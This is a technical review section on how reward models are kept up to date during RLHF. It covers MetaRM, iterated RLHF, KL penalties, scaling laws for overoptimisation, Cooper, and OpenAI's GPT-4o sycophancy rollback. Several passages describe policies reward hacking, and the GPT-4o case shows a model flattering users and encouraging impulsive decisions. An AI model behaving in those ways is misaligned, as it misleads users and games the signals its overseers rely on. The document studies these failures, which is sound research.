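In *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to adapt a reward model for language models to a changing policy. As the policy learned, their reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain, but their method, MetaRM, uses only the original comparisons and unlabelled responses from the current policy.

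MetaRM first measures how far apart the scores of k responses to the same prompt are:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2} \sum_{i<j} \sigma\left(\left| r_{\theta}(s_i) - r_{\theta}(s_j) \right|\right)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a score gap into a number between 0 and 1, and Dou and colleagues used five responses per prompt. Each update then has two steps:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta \nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta')$$

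The first step moves the weights in the direction that spreads the scores further apart. The second step uses the original comparisons to compute the gradient of the usual preference loss at the shifted weights. It then applies that gradient to the weights from before the shift, and the program discards the shifted weights.

For a small shift, the loss on an original comparison is approximately

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) + \eta\, \nabla L(\theta) \cdot \nabla J(\theta)$$

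The dot product is negative when spreading out the new scores also improves the reward model's fit to the old comparison, and positive when it worsens that fit. Dou and colleagues conclude that MetaRM learns more from comparisons of the first kind.

The Bradley-Terry loss suggests the opposite. Suppose two comparisons each have a score gap of 1.0 in favour of the preferred response, so the loss gradient with respect to each gap has magnitude 0.27. The spreading step raises the first gap to 1.5 and lowers the second to 0.5, which changes the magnitudes to 0.18 and 0.38. The second comparison, which conflicts with spreading, then has about twice as much influence as the first.

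If the scores were a linear function of the weights, this reweighting would leave the new responses' scores slightly less spread out than ordinary training would. A large network isn't linear, and Dou and colleagues measured wider gaps after MetaRM than after ordinary training, but their expansion doesn't explain why.

### Can spreading scores add information about preferences?

J depends only on the size of each gap between scores, so increasing it pushes two scores further apart in whatever order they already have. If the reward model scores the worse response slightly higher, increasing J makes that mistake larger. All the information about what people prefer still comes from the old comparisons.

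MetaRM could still help if those comparisons contain relevant information that ordinary training underuses. For example, the current policy's responses may differ mainly in how clearly they explain a calculation, and people may have decided a few of the old comparisons on that basis. If the responses differ in a new way, such as a kind of flattery that no one has compared, the old answers can't show whether it is good or bad. The method also assumes that people would still give the same answers, so it doesn't protect against the changes in preference that Son and colleagues studied.

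Similar scores are sometimes correct. Dou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes a language model's responses less varied, and a reward model should give two nearly identical responses about the same score.

They tested MetaRM on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, they adapted the reward model to responses from the latest policy and then trained the policy again. The table shows how often human judges preferred the new responses, followed by how often they preferred those of the model before any reinforcement learning. The rest were ties.

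| Round | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Summaries (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 48 / 20 | 44 / 17 | 54 / 30 |
| 2 | 63 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 57 / 31 |
| 3 | 72 / 6 | 69 / 2 | 63 / 22 |
| 4 | 68 / 5 | 65 / 12 | 77 / 16 |
| 5 | | | 69 / 19 |

The win rate rises for three or four rounds and then falls. With 100 prompts per comparison, a drop of four to eight points in any one column could be chance, but the drop appears in all three columns and also when GPT-4 is the judge. One would expect such a limit if each round left less to learn from the old comparisons.

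The early gains are large, but their cause is uncertain. In Dou and colleagues' comparison, the best round on each task beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 58% to 18% on harmlessness and 67% to 5% on helpfulness. They report no version with the same repeated rounds but without the spreading step, so some of the gain may come from the extra training. Changing the size of the spreading step tenfold barely affected the results. They interpret this as stability, but it could also mean that the step contributes little.

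The reward model's accuracy on newly labelled comparisons of the latest responses would be more direct evidence, but the paper reports accuracy only on held-out comparisons from the original data. MetaRM and ordinary training did about equally well on those, which shows that the spreading step did not damage what the model had already learned.

### Preparing for a domain without comparisons

Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trains a single reward model that should work in subject areas where nobody has compared any responses. The inner level tunes a language model on texts from one training domain, giving each text y for a prompt x a weight that depends on its reward:

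$$-\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\, \ln \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here π is the probability the policy gives to the text, and β now controls how strongly the reward matters. With β = 1, a text with a reward of 1 counts 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of 0. The outer level checks whether the tuned model gives people's preferred responses a higher probability than rejected ones, and adjusts the reward model accordingly. It repeats this over many domains.

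In a new domain, the reward model stays fixed. Only the policy adapts, using example texts from that domain, so the method needs suitable text but no new comparisons. It also assumes that people's preferences carry over from the training domains.

Jia tested it on four kinds of product review and 18 subject areas of Reddit questions, keeping the test domains out of training. On the Reddit questions, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the best-liked human answers 67% of the time on average. A conventional reward model trained on the same preferences, followed by reinforcement learning in the new domain, reached 60% and is the fairest comparison. Supervised training alone reached 55%. The advantage held in all six groups of subjects, though GPT-4 was the only judge of these answers.

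The method has a convergence theorem, but like PARL's analysis, the theorem assumes a unique optimum, which a large neural network may not have. Even under that assumption, the bound includes an error term that more training doesn't remove.

### Treating each user as a task

Work from 2025 and 2026 applies the same idea to people. Users disagree about what makes a good response, but few will answer enough comparisons to train a reward model of their own. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, treat each user as a separate MAML task. Their reward model, MRM, combines a small number of shared scoring functions φ, with separate weights for each user u:

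$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

Meta-learning trains both the shared functions and the starting weights. A new user's comparisons change only that user's weights, in one or a few gradient steps. Cai and colleagues used just two shared functions and found that adding more did not noticeably help. During meta-training, they also emphasized users whose preferences the model still predicted badly after adapting.

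Other methods use similar building blocks but find the user's weights differently. *LoRe* (2025) also fits them to a few labelled examples, but without a meta-learned start. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) fits them by logistic regression on a few dozen comparisons. Because this problem is convex, training to convergence gives an equally good fit from any starting point. A meta-learned start therefore matters only when adaptation stops early, as it does in MRM, where the start keeps the weights of a user with few comparisons close to those that suited other people.

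Some methods adapt to new users without gradient steps. *CoPL* (2025) represents a new user by a weighted average of earlier users who gave similar answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a network that reads a user's comparisons and outputs the weights in a single pass.

Cai and colleagues compared several methods on users who were not in the training data. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly. In the conversation data, each user had about six conversations, half of which were available for adaptation. In the summary data, each new user supplied 50 comparisons.

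| Method | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| One reward model for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 |
| *LoRe* | 63.1 | 68.6 |
| MRM | 64.9 | 69.0 |

MRM gains only about one percentage point over a reward model that ignores individual differences. In the conversations, where feedback is scarcest, fitting separate weights without meta-learning lowered MRM's accuracy to 63.1%, which was worse than not personalising. Meta-learning helped here mainly by preventing overfitting to a handful of answers.

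Averages also hide large differences between users. In the conversations, MRM's accuracy was 38% for the tenth of new users it predicted worst, below the 50% expected from guessing. Chance explains part of this, since each user had few test comparisons and this group was selected for its low accuracy.

Cai and colleagues also did not train a language model on these rewards, so it is unknown whether one extra correct prediction in a hundred would lead to responses that users notice are better. A policy trained on a reward fitted to so few answers might also quickly learn to exploit the reward's errors, a risk they mention. Their method also treats a user's preferences as fixed while it adapts.

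## How are reward models updated when the agent is a language model?

Language model developers usually update the reward model in a few large rounds, partly because training the policy takes far more computation than teaching a simulated robot to walk. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two or more responses to each of many prompts.
2. People pick the best response to each prompt.
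3. The developer trains a reward model on these choices, often together with those from earlier rounds.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model.

The next round starts with responses from the new policy. The reference model is usually the language model before any reinforcement learning.

Because the reward model stays fixed during step 4, the penalty has to do much of the work that frequent updates do for robots.

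### How the penalty limits distribution shift

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted the penalty from the reward model's score:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the score of response y to prompt x, π and ρ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model write that response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is measured in nats and is zero when the two models behave identically.

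Suppose the reference model produces a certain response once in 1,000 attempts and the policy now produces it once in ten. The ratio is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the response loses 0.46 points.

The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to

$$\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the reference model writes an exploit once in a million attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above every other response, the best policy with β = 0.5 writes it about seven times in a million. With β = 0.1 the policy writes it 2% of the time, and with β = 0.05 almost always. If the comparisons came from the reference model, they almost certainly contain no example of this exploit. The penalty limits distribution shift because it is highest for the responses that people are least likely to have compared.

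After the first round, people have also compared responses from newer policies, so the reward model may be reliable for policies further from the reference model. A penalty with the same β may then be stricter than necessary. It also discourages good new responses as much as exploits. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes this drawback as less room for the policy to explore.

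In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β automatically to hold the divergence near a target. The program raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The targets were 6 nats for vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text, with continuations of 24 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### From continuous collection to rounds

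In Ziegler and colleagues' online version, people kept comparing responses from the current policy while it trained, rather than in separate rounds. The program retrained the reward model 19 times during a run of 2 million responses and requested labels at a decreasing rate, much as Christiano and colleagues had done. It spaced the retrainings by the number of labels. If that number was the same between retrainings, the first came after about 51,000 responses and the last after about 1.55 million.

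Each time Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model, they started from the original language model with a new random output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. PEBBLE instead continues training from its current weights. To keep the reward scale steady, Ziegler and colleagues normalised each new reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's responses.

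They compared this with an offline version, which collected every label from the original language model. The two versions did equally well at writing cheerful or vivid text with 5,000 labels. In summarization, with 60,000 labels, the online version won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles in the detailed results. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

Each comparison used 1,024 texts, so these margins are too large to come from the choice of texts, but they may reflect differences between training runs. On Reddit, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, although more labels should have helped. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the online version's advantage on an automatic measure of news summaries could be largely noise.

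Regular retraining also didn't protect against poor labels. The online model copied whole sentences from the source text 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, keeping the reward model up to date would only have made it learn this shortcut more faithfully.

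They said the online system made this harder to notice. By the time a careless labeller was identified, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. The software was also complicated, and a bug in any part stopped the whole system. They concluded that separate rounds were the right compromise, because people could check each batch of labels before the reward model learned from it.

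### How far can the policy move before its score misleads?

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these, then trained policies against the smaller models. The gold model's score served as the measure of true quality throughout training.

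Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. For illustration, a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 put the peak at d = 7.4, or about 55 nats, with a gold score of 1.48. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before quality fell.

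More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training for four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than training for one, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons worked much better.

Runs with different penalty strengths β followed the same curve of gold score against divergence, and a stronger penalty only made the policy settle earlier on it. Gao and colleagues compared this to stopping training early, though they cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings. On this evidence, a penalty can keep the policy from reaching the region where the reward model fails, but can't improve the reward model there.

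How far a policy can safely move should also depend on how many comparisons its reward model was trained on. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this relationship. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses the question by treating the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

Gao and colleagues did use their formula to predict the benefit of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh reward model every time, the scores add up to

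$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

The gain over a single round is bd ln k. In the example, four rounds covering the same total distance would raise the gold score from 1.48 to 3.53. The gain comes from replacing each reward model before the policy has moved far enough to exploit it.

This prediction is too optimistic to take literally, because it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Under those assumptions, four rounds would also move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high, and more rounds would raise it without limit. Gao and colleagues noted that the formula must fail for very short rounds, since its slope is infinite at d = 0. They left tests of repeated rounds to future work.

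### Four rounds of retraining

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a test in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They credit a 2022 Anthropic paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant with the first use of repeated rounds of RLHF. Anthropic's reward models were unreliable for high-scoring responses because the comparisons contained few of them. Anthropic collected new comparisons of the improved policy's responses to fill that gap.

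Wolf and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a collection for simulating this kind of training. The policy had 410 million parameters and most of the reward models had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters played the human judge. In each of four rounds:

1. The latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the large model picked the better one.
2. A new reward model trained on the comparisons for five passes, always starting from the same base model.
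3. The policy trained for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the researchers compared the reward model's scores with the judge's on 2,000 unseen instructions.

They set β to 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats would lower the policy's reward by only 0.02 points. The experiment therefore shows how well retraining works with almost no penalty.

They tested training the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on a sample of 1,000 drawn equally from all rounds, and on all comparisons collected so far. In these tests, the policy restarted each round from the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

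In the first round, the judge's score collapsed beyond a divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence with all three methods. Keeping every comparison worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling the comparisons came second, slightly ahead of using only the newest ones.

Keeping the comparisons from every round helps partly because it gives the reward model more data. By round four, that model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Wolf and colleagues note this, but they didn't test a single round with 4,000 comparisons from the original policy, so a developer can't tell from their results how much of the improvement required several rounds.

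The version that used only the newest comparisons gives clearer evidence that fresh responses matter. Its first and fourth rounds had the same number of comparisons, the same reward model size and the same starting policy. They differed mainly in which policy had written the compared responses, and the fourth round performed much better at high divergence. This result comes from four runs, compared with eight for the others.

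Keeping old comparisons may also help because each new policy is trained from the original model again. The first round's comparisons cover the early part of that training, and later rounds cover the end. The reward model has to guide the new policy through both stages, as McKinney and colleagues' experiments with running robots suggested.

Wolf and colleagues also tried reusing earlier reward models. They averaged the scores of all the reward models so far, took the lowest score, or averaged the models' weights. With the small reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score worked substantially better, and by round four both came close to the results from keeping all the comparisons.

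Averaging the scores of old and new reward models can dilute a correction. Suppose three older models score an exploit at +1 and the newest, trained on comparisons that include it, scores it at −1. The average is still +0.5, while the lowest score is −1. But taking the lowest score can preserve an old mistake if an early model wrongly gave a good response a low score.

Over the rounds, the reward model's average score moved closer to the judge's, but most methods gained little after the third round. Some over-optimisation remained after four rounds, whatever choices the researchers made. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores from the two models and found a problem that the averages did not fully show. In every round, the mismatch grew again at high divergence, most rapidly in the first.

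More rounds of retraining might not produce a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on the behaviour it produces. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem under which repeated retraining converges to such a model, but it requires that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the responses. Reinforcement learning doesn't generally meet that condition, since a slight change in scores can change which kind of response scores highest.

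### Where should each round's policy start?

A new round can start from the original model and discard what the policy has learned, or continue from the latest policy and keep its bad habits too. If the reference model is also the starting point of each round, and each round finds the best policy exactly, the formula for that policy shows what is at stake. After two rounds with reward models r₁ and r₂, the two options give

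$$\text{restart: } \rho\, e^{\,r_2/\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{continue: } \rho\, e^{\,(r_1+r_2)/\beta}$$

A restarted policy depends only on the newest reward model, while a continued policy depends on the sum of all of them.

Suppose β is 1 and the original model is equally likely to give an honest answer or an exploit. The first reward model wrongly scores the exploit 2 points above the honest answer, so the trained policy gives the exploit 88% of the time. The second reward model correctly scores the exploit 1 point below the honest answer. A policy restarted from the original model then gives the exploit 27% of the time, but a policy continued from the previous round still gives it 73% of the time and would need two more rounds with the corrected reward model to reach 27%.

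By the same arithmetic, continuing works better when the early reward models were right. If both rounds correctly score a good response 1 point above the alternative, the restarted policy produces it 73% of the time and the continued one 88%. The continued policy can also drift further overall, because each round's penalty measures only the distance from that round's starting point.

Wolf and colleagues tested both options and a compromise, linear interpolation towards initialisation (LITI). LITI starts the next round part of the way between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights:

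$$\theta_{\text{start, new}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{start, old}} + \eta\,\theta_{\text{final, old}}$$

With η = 1, this is the same as continuing from the latest policy.

Restarting the policy was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the latest policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies with the same sampling of comparisons improved every round. LITI also improved on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

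The loss of variety made recovery harder than the formula implies, because a policy that has narrowed to a few kinds of response rarely produces the better answers that a later reward model would score highly.

These results don't show that restarting is always best. The experiments used almost no penalty and 6,000 steps per round, so the early policies could easily go wrong. LITI improved with the larger reward model, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might match restarting after more rounds. Continuing should also be safer if developers stop each round before quality starts to fall, though they would need fresh judgements of the responses to know when that happens.

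### Would a model that compares two responses need less updating?

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They argue that it depends less than a reward model on which policy generated the training data, so developers could keep it from round to round and add new comparisons instead of retraining it from scratch.

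They argue that even with unlimited data, a reward model would have to give each response a single score, and the best compromise could depend on which pairs occur most often. A preference model could store a separate answer for each pair.

Suppose people compare three responses and prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each with probability 0.73. The Bradley-Terry model can't fit all three probabilities with one set of scores. In this model, a probability of 0.73 requires a score gap of 1. If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, then A is 2 points above C, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C with probability 0.88.

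If the policy writes almost only A and C, most comparisons are between those two, and the fitted gap between them is about 1. If it writes almost only B, nearly all of the few informative comparisons involve B, and the fitted gap between A and C grows to about 2. The reward model changes even though people's preferences stay the same. A preference model could learn a probability of 0.73 for each pair in both cases.

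However, the argument depends on people's choices breaking the Bradley-Terry rule. If they preferred A to C with probability 0.88, the same score gaps would fit all three pairs, no matter how often each occurred. With unlimited data covering every response, the policy would then change at most the zero point of the scores, which does not affect the predictions.

Real data are also limited, and Munos and colleagues acknowledge that a preference model may then still depend on where the data came from. If the policy starts producing a kind of flattery that is missing from the human comparisons, both the reward model and the preference model have to extrapolate. The preference model may need more data, because ten responses form 45 pairs but have only nine independent score gaps for a reward model to learn.

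The reward also changes during training under this method. Munos and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy whose responses people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. During training, a response's reward is the probability, according to the preference model, that it beats an opponent's response. In their main algorithm, the opponent is a mixture of the current and original policies, so it improves as the policy does. A response that beat the opponent 90% of the time early in training may do so only 60% of the time later, so its reward falls even though the preference model hasn't changed.

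Munos and colleagues' experiments on summaries don't test how much either model depends on its training data. When another language model judged the summaries, the best version of their algorithm beat a policy trained on a conventional reward model 60% of the time. They say this isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches because the learned models may differ in quality. A direct test would train both kinds of model on the same comparisons from an old policy, then measure how accurately each predicts people's choices between responses from a new one.

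### Updating the reward model at every step

Some recent methods give up separate rounds and update the reward model and the policy together. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, did this for mathematics problems with known answers. Each training step has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem. The reward model compares them with the known answer and scores them, and the policy updates on those scores.
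2. A rule-based program picks a solution that it recognises as correct. Another language model rewrites this solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. The reward model then takes a gradient step to score the correct version higher.

In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of all correct solutions, often because it couldn't find answers written in an unusual format. Cooper therefore uses the program to choose training examples and the reward model to score the policy's solutions.

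The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems for two small language models.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B (%) | Llama-3.2-1B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.9 | 38.5 |
| Rule-based program alone | 57.5 | 42.2 |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2 | 24.8 |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0 | 42.7 |

(The paper prints 38.9 for the fixed reward model with Qwen, but its five individual scores average 29.2.)

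With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's accuracy on one problem set collapsed around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly the maximum of 1. With updates, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept rising. This is strong evidence that updating prevented reward hacking in this setting. But the updated reward model gained only about half a percentage point over the rule-based program alone, and Hong and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs.

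With constant updating, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed near 89.7%, fluctuating by less than half a point. That rules out a general decline, but the fixed reward model had scored 89.4% on the same test and still led the policy to collapse. The test evidently missed the solutions that the policy learned to exploit.

Hong and colleagues compared updating at every step only with never updating, so their results don't show how often to update. Cooper also relies on a program that can identify correct answers during training. No such program exists for most questions about which response people prefer, and asking a person at every step would bring back the difficulties that led Ziegler and colleagues to favour rounds.

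Like MetaRM, other methods try to improve the reward model without asking people again. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) improves it with a self-supervised objective on the policy's own responses. It also describes R2M, which feeds the policy's internal representations into the reward model so that the reward model can adapt as the policy changes. Both methods address reward models that go out of date during training.

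The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that training on purely self-generated rewards often fails to produce a reliable judge, and concludes that human preference data remain necessary. It also warns that a policy and reward model that change together may settle on a less obvious form of reward hacking. Scores could then look steady because the reward model had adapted to the policy's faults.

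### A new feedback signal in GPT-4o

Developers of commercial systems may change the reward by adding a source of feedback as well as by retraining a reward model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that went wrong partly because OpenAI had added a source of feedback. Reinforcement learning for these updates combines several reward signals, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. OpenAI trained and released five major updates in the year after GPT-4o's launch.

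OpenAI's update of 25 April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings had probably amplified the problem, because they can favour agreeable responses. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

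Adding a new signal can reverse a preference even if the old signal doesn't change. Suppose a flattering response scores 0.5 points below an honest one on the main signal but 3 points above it on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 80% and user ratings have a weight of 20%, the flattering response scores higher overall by 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 points. These numbers are invented because OpenAI didn't publish its weights.

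The case is only partial evidence about feedback signals, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI thought each change might have contributed, but it published no test of the ratings alone and did not say that it had retrained a reward model on them. The problem it described differs from a reward model going out of date, because even recent ratings from current users can reward the wrong thing.

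Tests before the release didn't prevent it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The measures in OpenAI's user trials normally include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model trained to earn those ratings could be expected to do well.
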